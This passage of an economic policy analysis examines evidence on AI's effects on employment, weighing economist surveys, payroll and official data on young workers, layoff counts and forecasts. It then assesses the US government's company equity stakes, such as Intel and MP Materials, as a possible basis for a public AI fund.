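Surveys of economists can supply the numbers that the statement lacks, and they also record disagreement. On 9 June, five weeks before the statement, The Wall Street Journal published the views of 16 leading economists in *Economists Weigh In on the Future of Work and AI* (2026). Platformer's newsletter article *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* (2026) gives the totals and compares them with the statement. The University of Chicago's business school had polled its standing panel of economists in May, and Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education* (2026) reports the results. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a longer exercise with 69 economists, some of them Nobel winners. In July, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-listings site, began a quarterly survey of economists and labour-market experts.

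| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025 to February 2026 | 69 | How likely is "rapid" AI progress by 2030? | 14% on average |
| Clark Center, May 2026 | 41 | Will AI substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries within ten years? | 9% agree, 25% disagree, almost two-thirds uncertain |
| The Wall Street Journal, June 2026 | 16 | What will AI do to the total number of jobs? | 8 no net change, 5 net losses, 3 net growth |
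| Indeed Hiring Lab, July 2026 | up to 120 | What will AI do to US employment over the next year? | 52% at least a mild drag, 35% net gain, 13% no effect |

These results seem to contradict the statement, but two people who signed it in July were also among the Journal's 16: Acemoglu, as the MIT Stone Center noted, and Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economist. One explanation is that the Journal's totals are net changes. If AI eliminated three million jobs and employers created three million others, the net change would be zero, but three million people would still have lost their work. Anyone designing a fund for displaced workers needs an estimate of the gross losses, which the Journal's totals do not include.

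The Clark Center's question has a similar limitation. Official unemployment rates count only people who are looking for work, so someone who gives up and retires early disappears from them. Erik Hurst of Chicago commented in the poll that technologies which displace labour have historically lowered participation, meaning the share of adults who work or want to, and left unemployment alone. James Stock of Harvard also thought a fall in participation more likely. The panel was readier to predict lower pay. 51% agreed that AI would reduce the earning potential of substantial numbers of highly skilled workers, and 13% disagreed. (The Clark Center gives more weight to answers from economists who say they are confident.)

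The Forecasting Research Institute comes closest to quantifying the statement's warning. In its "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. The economists gave this about one chance in seven. If it happened, their median forecast was that labor force participation would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed roughly half of the fall to AI, which the institute equates to 10 million jobs. That figure fits the forecast for 2050, when half of the 7.6-point fall would be 3.8 points, or about 10.5 million people at the institute's rate of 2.76 million per point. The same method gives nearly 5 million by 2030. Unemployment would reach only about 6%, which is consistent with Hurst's comment.

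The economists were very unsure of these figures. Their 80% range for participation in 2050 under rapid progress ran from 45.5% to 61%. Without that assumption, they expected growth and employment to stay near their historical trends. Their expectations for the technology were close to those of AI experts. They put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%, and the AI experts put it at 62%. According to the abstract of the full working paper, also called *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the experts disagree mainly about AI's economic effects and much less about how fast it will improve.

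A 14% chance is consistent with everything in the statement, because a one in seven chance of losing millions of jobs is a good reason to prepare. But a case for the fund requires the claim that AI will displace workers on a scale that calls for public money, and a 14% chance is weaker support for that. The figure may also be out of date, since the economists answered before March 2026 and AI has advanced quickly since then. In Indeed's July survey, 61% of respondents said that over the past year they had raised their estimate of AI's potential to displace college-educated workers.

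Indeed's main result, 52%, is less alarming than it may sound. Only 70 to 100 people answered several of the AI questions. If this was one of them, two or three different answers would have removed the majority. The same panel expected unemployment to rise only from 4.2% to about 4.4% by the end of the year, so the "drag" they had in mind was small. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, reported in August that there was no widespread displacement so far, although young workers were falling behind.

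Macroeconomists surveyed in late November by the Financial Times and Chicago's business school pointed to a different danger, a collapse in AI spending. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), they expected no recession soon but thought such a collapse was the most likely cause of the next one. In that case, people would lose their jobs because AI had disappointed investors, and a public fund full of AI shares would lose value just as they needed help.

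### Criticism and replies

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, objected on X to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine, and thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Axios described the broader worry behind his objection, that governments could block enormous benefits by acting early against unknown risks.

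Acemoglu, who signed the statement but did not organise it, defended steering on the same site. AI companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and he said this amounts to an agenda for "displacing humans from meaningful work". In his view, companies left alone will build AI that replaces workers when they could have built AI that complements them. Korinek, one of the organisers, had already responded to Cochrane's point in the press release, saying that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

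The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will spread. Steam power spread over decades, so governments had time to see its effects before they legislated. If AI spreads within a few years, a government that waits for good evidence may have nothing ready when workers need it. If it spreads as slowly as steam did, Cochrane is probably right that early rules would be bad ones. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey leaned toward his view, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. His objection is weaker against the statement's call for research, and it applies more to Sanders's plan to put government representatives on company boards than to a fund that only holds shares.

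The Next Web found the statement empty, complaining that it had "no numbers, no bills, no institutions named". Cunningham's remark that "we are driving in the fog" is a fair answer, because people who cannot see far ahead have good reason to ask for better information before they choose a policy. But the remark also limits how far Schena can rely on the statement, since economists who say they cannot see what is coming give little support to the claim that mass displacement is on its way. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, did not sign. Lichtenberg quotes his criticism of how economists measure AI's reach into different jobs, but Slok had published it a week before the statement came out.

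### The laureates and public ownership

The press release quotes two of the 16 laureates, Spence and Acemoglu, and neither mentions public ownership of AI companies. Spence wants an "all hands on deck" effort to steer AI. Acemoglu wants to change what the companies build, whereas a fund would share out the profits from whatever they build. He could favour both, and public shareholders with enough votes might push companies in the direction he wants.

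Two signatories who are not laureates came closer to the subject. Agrawal said that whether AI raises living standards or "severely concentrates wealth" depends on how people redesign their political and economic systems. Bengio, in a comment that ABC News carried, called for "collective, democratic choices" rather than leaving the outcome to markets. Both remarks could equally support Sanders's bill or higher taxes.

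The Forecasting Research Institute asked its economists about six policies, none of which was a public stake in AI companies. The most popular was retraining for people who leave jobs at high risk of automation, which 71.8% supported. The economists were almost evenly divided on a universal basic income, with 37.4% for and 38.2% against, and expected it to reduce participation by two points. Of the economists, 45.9% opposed a tax on AI's computing power, and only 13.7% supported a government job guarantee, compared with 57.1% of the general public. A fund that spent its income on retraining would probably appeal to them more than one that sent every American the same cheque.

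## What employment data show about AI and jobs

US employment totals for late 2026 are weak, but they do not show the large-scale displacement that the July statement warns of. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that revisions lowered the job figures for the previous two months by another 78,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0%, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the drop to a shrinking labour force, which lost about 178,000 people that month and a million over the year.

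Some economists expect AI to harm workers this way, by pushing them out of the labour force without raising the unemployment rate. But retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labour force, and economists can't separate these causes using a national total. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the same report "awesomely strong" because, in his view, most people who want a job already have one. Finding an effect of AI requires comparing workers it should affect with similar workers it should not.

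### The Canaries study

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. Erik Brynjolfsson also helped to organise the July statement. The three economists used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms with over 26 million American workers. They kept only the firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which gave them between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted the occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do.

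Payroll records are timely, and there are enough of them to follow a narrow age group within a narrow set of jobs. But the sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations, and it leaves out any firm that closed before June 2026. Job titles were missing from roughly 30% of the records, and the economists filled them in where they could using the same worker's records from other months.

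First, they find no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, their employment fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. The headline figure of 19% comes from dividing one result by the other:

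1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19

For every 100 young people who worked in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. There would have been 110 if these occupations had kept pace with the rest. The shortfall is 21 jobs, or 19% of 110. Only 11 of those jobs ever existed, and the other 10 are jobs that would have been added, so the 19% figure does not mean that one in five young workers lost a job to AI.

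The comparison may also overstate the loss. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in others, so the gap counts that person twice. Exposed occupations had employed about 57% of this age group, and their decline alone would have reduced the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in other occupations offset most of that, and the total fell by 1.9%.

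The gap is still growing. On the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. (Earlier versions of the study led with 13% and then 16%, but those came from a regression that adjusted for events at each firm, so they can't be compared with the 19%.)

Employers opened the gap by hiring fewer young people. Young workers have left or lost their jobs less often since 2022, and that rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Young people's employment also fell most where people use AI to do a task outright. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors measured this with a public index of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which distinguishes between automating a task and helping a person with it. One standard deviation more automation was associated with about 10% lower employment among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the difference shrank steadily with age.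 Helpful use had no clear relation to young people's employment and a slightly positive one to that of workers over 40. Base pay barely diverged between more and less exposed occupations, although the records omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in the more exposed ones.

### Rival explanations for weak youth hiring

Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways besides their exposure to AI. More of them require a degree, more can be done from home, and many are in industries that hired heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with controls, this time between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

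| Control | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Controlling for sensitivity to interest rates makes almost no difference to the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Rates were a possible explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher borrowing costs affected software firms. Excluding computer occupations or all technology firms also changes the gap little.

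Remote work is a more disputed explanation. It may make employers reluctant to hire beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the same method, as closely as they could, to payroll data and still found an effect of exposure. They attribute the disagreement to differences between the datasets.

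Education is the most serious difficulty. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the gap, and the range then just includes zero. If graduates' job prospects worsened for a reason other than AI, such as schooling lost to the pandemic, the smaller figure is the better one. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so the share of graduates may be another measure of exposure to AI, in which case controlling for it would remove part of AI's effect. No statistical test can settle which reading is right. However, a similar gap appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which is evidence against the education explanation.

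The end of the pandemic boom may also explain part of the decline. Exposed occupations pulled ahead of the others by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and have since fallen back by about 30. Roughly 13 of those points undo the boom, which is where a correction would normally stop, but the other 17 take young workers below where they stood in 2018 and 2019. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, calls the findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" and says that the results that adjust for each firm's overall hiring had become more sensitive to how the economists set up the calculation.

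The simplest alternative to AI as an explanation for young workers' difficulties is weak hiring overall. Rodgers and Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market, in which employers keep their staff but recruit few new people. This hurts people who don't yet have a job, whether or not AI can do the work they are looking for. It explains why young people fare worse than older people, but it less easily explains why young people in the most automated occupations fare worse than other young people.

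### Official statistics

A payroll company's clients may be unusual, so it matters whether government data show the same gap. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for it in two public sources. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators come from employers' records and group workers by industry. The Current Population Survey, the household survey that Verasight used for its weighting, groups workers by occupation but includes far fewer people.

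In the employers' records, which cover 21 states, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 13% in the most exposed industries between 2022 and the end of 2025 and rose by about 9% in other industries. Young workers' employment in the exposed industries therefore fell 20% relative to the others, close to the payroll figure. Among people aged 35 to 44, the relative fall was only about 5%. Meng and Chen adjust for this smaller fall because it may reflect problems in those industries unrelated to age, which leaves a relative fall of about 16% for the younger group.

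Young workers also do worse in the household survey, but by a smaller margin. Their employment was flat in exposed occupations and grew by about 8% in other occupations.

| Data | Period | Young workers in exposed jobs compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls, by occupation | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% behind |
| Employers' records, by industry, 21 states | 2022 to end of 2025 | 20% behind |
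| Current Population Survey, by occupation | 2022 to July 2025–September 2026 | 7% behind |
| American Community Survey, by occupation | 2022 to 2024 | 2 points behind |

The rows use somewhat different age bands and definitions of "exposed", so small differences between them mean little. The last row comes from Brynjolfsson and his co-authors, who found a 13-point gap in their own data for the same two years. The two sources agree well on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration, where the Census Bureau had recently changed how it weights the survey. The gap is therefore much better established for office work than for the economy as a whole.

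Meng and Chen also followed the industries now classed as exposed to AI through the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. On the measure that now shows young workers falling behind by 16%, they fell behind by about 15% and 18% in those recessions. AI chatbots cannot have caused those earlier gaps, which weakens the case that AI caused the present one. However, employers in these industries also shed older workers in the earlier episodes, whereas older workers' employment held steady this time. There was also no recession between 2022 and 2025. In ordinary periods from 2004 to 2019, the measure mostly stayed between −8% and +9%, so the present gap is similar to those in past recessions but unusual for a growing economy.

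Two of their checks weaken the case further. When they shuffled the exposure scores at random among industries in the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles gave a gap as large as the real one, so some of the gap may be due to differences between sectors rather than to AI. The gap in the household survey shrank from 12% to 2% when they gave every combination of state and occupation equal weight. They neither attribute the decline to AI nor rule out AI as a cause.

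L. C. Tucker's Census Bureau working paper, published in April, also used the employers' records. Early-career employment was 12% lower after ten quarters in the combinations of industry and state most exposed to AI, according to a summary by Silicon Canals. In a review of the research, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) noted that some of this difference may have started before ChatGPT. The review also cites Johnston and Makridis, who used American data up to 2024 and found that exposure was associated with higher employment in a sector.

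### Null results and other countries

In October 2025, Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* reported that exposure to AI had no visible relation to changes in employment or unemployment. It also found that Americans were moving between occupations slightly faster than in the past, but that this change had begun before AI was in wide use. In Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the researchers reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the share of workers in the most threatened occupations would be shrinking, but that share was stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

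This does not contradict the Canaries study, which also found little change overall. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a large change among them hardly moves a national average. The Yale data also stop around the summer of 2025, and nearly all of the gap that Meng and Chen found in the household survey appeared from July 2025 onward.

The strongest null result comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers and employers whether they used AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. This let them compare users with non-users instead of guessing from job titles. Most employers in exposed occupations had adopted chatbots, and workers said they were more productive. Pay and hours did not change, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's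 release. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reports that this also held for early-career jobs.

That is better evidence of cause than anything available for the United States, but it describes conditions around the end of 2024. Comparing adopters with non-adopters would also miss any harm that affects both, for instance if employers everywhere postponed hiring because they expected AI to improve.

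Findings from Sweden fall somewhere in between. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, found that employers' workforces became older after generative AI arrived, with no matching fall in their total demand for labour. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of jobs was down 5.5%. The researchers attribute part of the weakness to the central bank's interest rate rises in 2022.

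### How economists measure exposure

All of these results except the Danish ones depend on a list of which jobs are exposed to AI. The Canaries study and Meng and Chen both rely mainly on scores that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. The scores treat an occupation as a set of tasks. A task gets a full point if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, half a point if the model would need extra software to do so, and otherwise nothing. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, of which four get a full point and four get half, would score (4 + 2) / 10 = 0.6. In the version used here, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged what a model could do.

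The score doesn't measure whether anyone uses AI for the task, whether using it is worth the cost, or whether a worker who finishes in half the time will become twice as valuable or redundant. A high score is therefore consistent with either more jobs or fewer.

Other researchers measure exposure differently, and Lichtenberg reported a comparison of five measures by Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok. Two use records of what people do with chatbots, one with Claude and the other with Microsoft's Copilot. A third uses experts' judgments of which skills AI could in theory replace. The fourth uses ChatGPT's ratings of how useful it would be for each task, and the fifth counts mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. Slok found that the results differ most for telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, whose jobs are usually described as at risk. He says this is because some of the measures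 don't account for whether anyone has adopted the technology or would find it worth the money.

Telemarketers' work consists almost entirely of language, so any measure of what AI could do will rate them highly. But they have little reason to open a chatbot during a call, and if an employer replaces its call centre with an automated system, chatbot records won't show the lost jobs. Advertisements for telemarketers don't ask for AI skills either. For writers, chatbot records can instead overstate the use of AI. The Claude index assigns conversations to tasks, so a student who asks for help with an essay adds to the apparent use of AI in writers' work.

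The choice of measure affects the results from the household survey more than those from the payroll data. In the payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five alternative measures, and young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10% to 13% under all five. In the household survey, Meng and Chen's 12% gap drops to about 7% with either of two other measures, and is then too small to distinguish from chance.

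### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Much of the news about AI and jobs draws on monthly counts by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs. It tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026) and attributed 28% of them to AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). From January to November 2026, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of the total, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) from CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site. In the same months of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5% of the total (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report*, 2025).

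AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because other cuts fell. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts in 2026 than a year earlier, chiefly because the government's mass dismissals of 2025 did not recur. This year's AI cuts would have been 12% of the 2025 total. AI cuts also vary widely from month to month, with about 1,300 or fewer in October and 20,992 in November, so a few large companies can determine a month's total. All 142,393 AI cuts together amount to less than 0.1% of the American labour force.

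The count is weak evidence of what AI has caused, because employers choose which reason to give and nobody checks it. A company that hired too many people in 2021, or whose sales are falling, will impress investors more by announcing that it is reorganising around AI than by admitting either problem. Another may cut staff to free money for data centres, in which case AI is the reason for the cuts but has not taken over anyone's work. TNW observed that companies were raising their spending on AI while cutting jobs.

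Announced job cuts may also come later or happen without dismissals. CME Group (2026) warns that the count must be "analyzed with caution", partly because it does not separate immediate layoffs from later ones. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and it may do much of that by not replacing people who leave.

The count can also understate AI's effect. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as the payroll data suggest, they have nothing to announce, and the count misses the largest effect found so far. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, thought the new development in November was that consumer-goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, which is a useful sign of what managers intend.

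### Forecasts of displacement

Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has estimated that more than 9% of the labour force, or about 15 million workers, could lose their jobs over a decade-long transition to AI. TNW's report on the Verasight survey quoted his estimate in the same passage as figures on actual layoffs, and the two are easily confused.

A measurement such as the 19% gap concerns jobs that employers have already filled or left empty, though a bad sample or a bad comparison can make it misleading. Future job losses cannot be sampled, so a forecast of displacement multiplies assumptions about how much of people's work AI will be able to do, how many employers will adopt it, and how often they will use the time saved to dismiss staff instead of producing more. If the true value of any one of these is half what the forecaster assumes, the job losses will be half as large too.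 TNW reports only one assumption behind the 15 million figure, that the transition takes ten years, so readers cannot check the figure.

The length of the transition matters a great deal, because the number of extra people unemployed at any moment is roughly

workers displaced per year × average years needed to find another job

The estimate of 15 million lost jobs is compatible with anything from a minor problem to a deep recession, depending on how quickly people lose their jobs and how long they take to find work. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, 1.5 million people lose their jobs each year. If each needs six months to find work, about 750,000 more people are unemployed at any time, which adds less than half a percentage point to the unemployment rate. If all 15 million lose their jobs within three years and still need six months to find work, the rate rises by 1.5 points.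 If the losses take ten years but each person needs two years to find work, it rises by 1.8 points.

Steady national totals neither refute nor support Briggs, because American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, and an extra 125,000 would be hard to notice. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that a jobs apocalypse is unlikely. TNW concluded that if he is right, a policy built on mass displacement solves the wrong problem.

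### Present harm and future risk

Schena's argument depends on AI displacing workers, now or soon, on a scale that calls for public money. So far, the only people with a good claim to have been harmed are those in their early twenties who would once have started work in an occupation exposed to AI. Their loss is probably real, and AI is probably part of the cause, since the timing, the workers' ages and the kind of AI use all fit. But controlling for education halves the estimated loss, and similar gaps opened in two recessions before generative AI existed.

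Most of these people have not ended up without work, either. In Meng and Chen's survey data, 72.3% of 22- to 25-year-olds had a job in the first ten months of 2022, and 72.0% had one between July 2025 and September 2026. The harm is more likely to be a worse first job, with less training and slower promotion, but nobody has followed these workers long enough to measure that.

This makes compensation difficult. A fund for displaced workers would presumably pay people who had lost a job, as unemployment insurance does, but a graduate who was never hired has no job loss to document. No individual could show that AI was the reason they were out of work. Money for training or for hiring beginners would reach more of the people AI had harmed, though it would also go to many it had not affected.

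The case for a fund is stronger as insurance against possible future losses, since it makes sense to insure before a loss appears and a fund takes years to build up. Schena also looks ahead, asking what would happen to the income if Washington later came to own AI shares. But pricing insurance requires some idea of how likely and how large the loss is, which the employment data cannot yet supply. The figure to watch is the rate at which experienced workers in exposed occupations leave or lose their jobs, which has fallen since 2022. If it begins to rise while the rest of the labour market is steady, that would be displacement as the July statement used the term.

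## The federal government's $27 billion in company stakes

Schena's $27 billion comes from a public tracker that researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) compile from open sources. As of July 2026, they had found 30 deals announced since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion in total. Each gives the government equity or quasi-equity, a claim similar to ownership but not ordinary shares. A common form of quasi-equity is a warrant, the right to buy shares later at a price fixed now. No federal agency publishes an official list, as Ehsan (2026) noted in *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, so Schena had to rely on an outside count.

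### The total and the agencies behind it

CFR has updated the tracker several times and gives the number of deals for each agency. The DFC in the table is the International Development Finance Corporation, the government's development bank.

| Version (2026) | Commerce | Defense | DFC | Energy | Sum | Deals by CFR's count | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 16 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 31 | 29 | $26.5 billion |
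| Early July | 17 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 32 | 30 | $26.7 billion |
| 30 July | 24 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 39 | 37 | $27.6 billion |

In every version, the agencies' figures add up to two more than the number of deals, most likely because a couple of deals involve two agencies. One is probably the deal with Korea Zinc, a South Korean metals company that plans a smelter in Tennessee. The Commerce and Defense Departments are both its partners, according to *The Shareholder State*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay on federal investment in minerals.

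Schena's total was a day out of date when Fortune published his article on 31 July, because CFR had just added seven deals. All were at Commerce, and they raised the value by only $0.9 billion. By late October there were 43 deals worth about $30 billion, according to 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Since early July, the number of deals had grown by more than 40% but their value by only about 12%, so most of the money was in the early deals.

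### Sectors and instruments

Semiconductors and critical minerals make up more than 80% of the stakes' value, or at least $22 billion, according to *When Washington Takes a Stake*, an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies of the 37 deals on the July list. Critical minerals are materials, such as lithium and rare earths, that industry needs and few countries supply. Quantum computing and energy account for much of the rest. The $8.9 billion Intel stake is a third of the total that Schena used.

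Splitting the money by type of instrument would be misleading because one deal often combines several. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests* reported that when the council's list had only 16 deals, half of them included debt, either a new loan or a change to an old one. The government's financial claims also vary widely.

| Company | Business | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|
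| Intel | Chips | Ordinary shares, 9.9% of the company, and a conditional warrant |
| MP Materials | Rare earths | Preferred shares with a 7% dividend, and a warrant |
| U.S. Steel | Steel | A golden share with a veto over certain decisions |
| Lithium Americas | Lithium | Warrants for 5% of the company at $0.01 a share, and 5% of its Nevada mining venture |
| Westinghouse | Nuclear power | A five-year option on 20% of the company, and power to force a stock-market listing if it is worth over $30 billion |
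| Korea Zinc | Metals | 40% of a joint venture that would own about 10% of the company |

Some of these claims are smaller or larger than they look. In the Korea Zinc deal, 40% of a 10% holding is about 4% of the company. In the Lithium Americas deal, a warrant to buy shares for a cent each is almost the same as a gift of shares. The company receives very little when the government uses the warrant, and every other shareholder then owns a smaller percentage of the company.

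The government owns part of some companies that supply the AI industry, or hope to, but it has no stake in any developer of frontier AI models, whose products might replace office workers. In July a stake in OpenAI was still only "potential", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. The four companies to which Commerce offered awards on 22 October work on nuclear fusion, chips and minerals.

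The federal government's most direct claim on money from the AI boom is a share of revenue from the chip designers Nvidia and AMD. They pay the government a portion of their revenue from certain sales to China in exchange for permission to make those sales. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compares this arrangement to equity because it can bring in money, but the government owns no shares in either company.

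### Intel

The government paid for its Intel shares with grants it had already awarded to the company, most of them under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The largest investment in the portfolio, at $8.9 billion, was therefore a change in the terms of old subsidies. The other 29 deals on Schena's list total about $17.8 billion.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's report on court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit over Intel's deal with the government. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief in August 2025 not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes record that the terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company", and the directors approved the deal two days later. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, alleges that they gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers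 reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December. Paisner wants the court to void the deal, so the government could lose its largest stake.

The headline figure for the Intel stake also includes shares that the government has not yet received. The Commerce Department got about two-thirds of the shares when the deal closed. Roytburg reported in July that the rest were in escrow, held by a third party until Intel reaches milestones in a Pentagon chip programme. Commerce has no board seat and no special right to information. It has a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but can use it only if Intel ceases to own at least 51% of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. This gives Intel's shareholders a reason to keep the foundry, because selling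 it could dilute their holdings.

In the August deal, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim money in some circumstances and to share in profits, which it had under an earlier CHIPS Act grant of $2.2 billion. Donald Trump ignored both this loss and the $8.9 billion when he said the country paid nothing for the shares, although the government arguably would have paid the $8.9 billion anyway.

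The government bought the shares at a discount, since Trump valued them at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, on the day the board approved the deal. The market price rose more than fivefold by late June 2026, then fell by more than half in just over five months. The values in the table cover all 433.3 million shares, including those in escrow, but exclude the warrant.

| Date | Share price | Value of the stake | Paper gain |
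|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (purchase) | $20.47 | $8.9 billion | – |
| 22 June 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion | $52.2 billion |
| Late July 2026 | about $97 | $42 billion | $33 billion |
| 27 October 2026 | $93.74 | $40.6 billion | $31.7 billion |
| 6 November 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 4 December 2026 (midday) | $59.70 | $25.9 billion | $17.0 billion |

In late July, when Schena's article appeared, the paper gain on this one holding was larger than the $26.7 billion the government had committed to all 30 deals. The gain has since fallen to about two-thirds of that sum, but the shares are still worth almost three times what the government paid. Trump told CNBC on 2 July that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months", as Phillips (2026) reported in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*. Even at the shares' record close, the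 gain was about $52 billion, and the government had sold nothing.

Most of the autumn's loss came quickly. Intel's shares fell 29% on 30 October, the day after it published its outlook, and Euronews' *Shareholders sue Intel after its shares plunge nearly 29%* (2026) reports the lawsuit that followed. They fell another 5% on 4 December, when chip stocks dropped after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had barely grown in two months and was nearly 20% below target. International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026) explains that investors feared lower spending on data centres. The government's largest holding therefore already rises and falls with expectations about AI, and a fund of AI developers' shares would probably do so even more.

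The government's stake in Intel produces no regular income because the company suspended its dividend in 2024. Only a sale would bring in money, and trying to sell nearly a tenth of the company at once would probably push the price down. Spending the stake's $17 billion on retraining would require a series of sales, and none has been announced.

### MP Materials and U.S. Steel

In MP Materials, the government bought a secure supply of magnets along with a claim on profits. The company runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to pay $400 million for preferred stock, which entitles its owner to a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything. At 7%, that comes to $28 million a year, or about eight cents per American. The department can also convert the preferred stock into ordinary shares:

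$400 million / $30.03 = 13.3 million shares

A warrant covers another 11.2 million shares at the same price. Together they would give the department about 15% of the company and make it the largest shareholder.

The rest of the package may matter more to MP Materials than the $400 million. The Defense Department promised to buy all the magnets from a new plant for ten years at no less than a guaranteed price, and added a loan for expansion. The guaranteed price protects the company if Chinese producers flood the market and prices collapse. But the government is now both a customer and a shareholder, so a generous price for magnets costs taxpayers money while raising the value of their shares. Part of any gain on the stock therefore comes from the government's own spending.

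The government's golden share in U.S. Steel, which dates from June 2025, gives it control but no money. The share carries "no conventional economic interest", according to the *Government Ownership Dashboard*, a list of federal stakes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said its purpose is to stop the company from making certain decisions without the president's approval. That veto may matter a lot to steelworkers in Pennsylvania.

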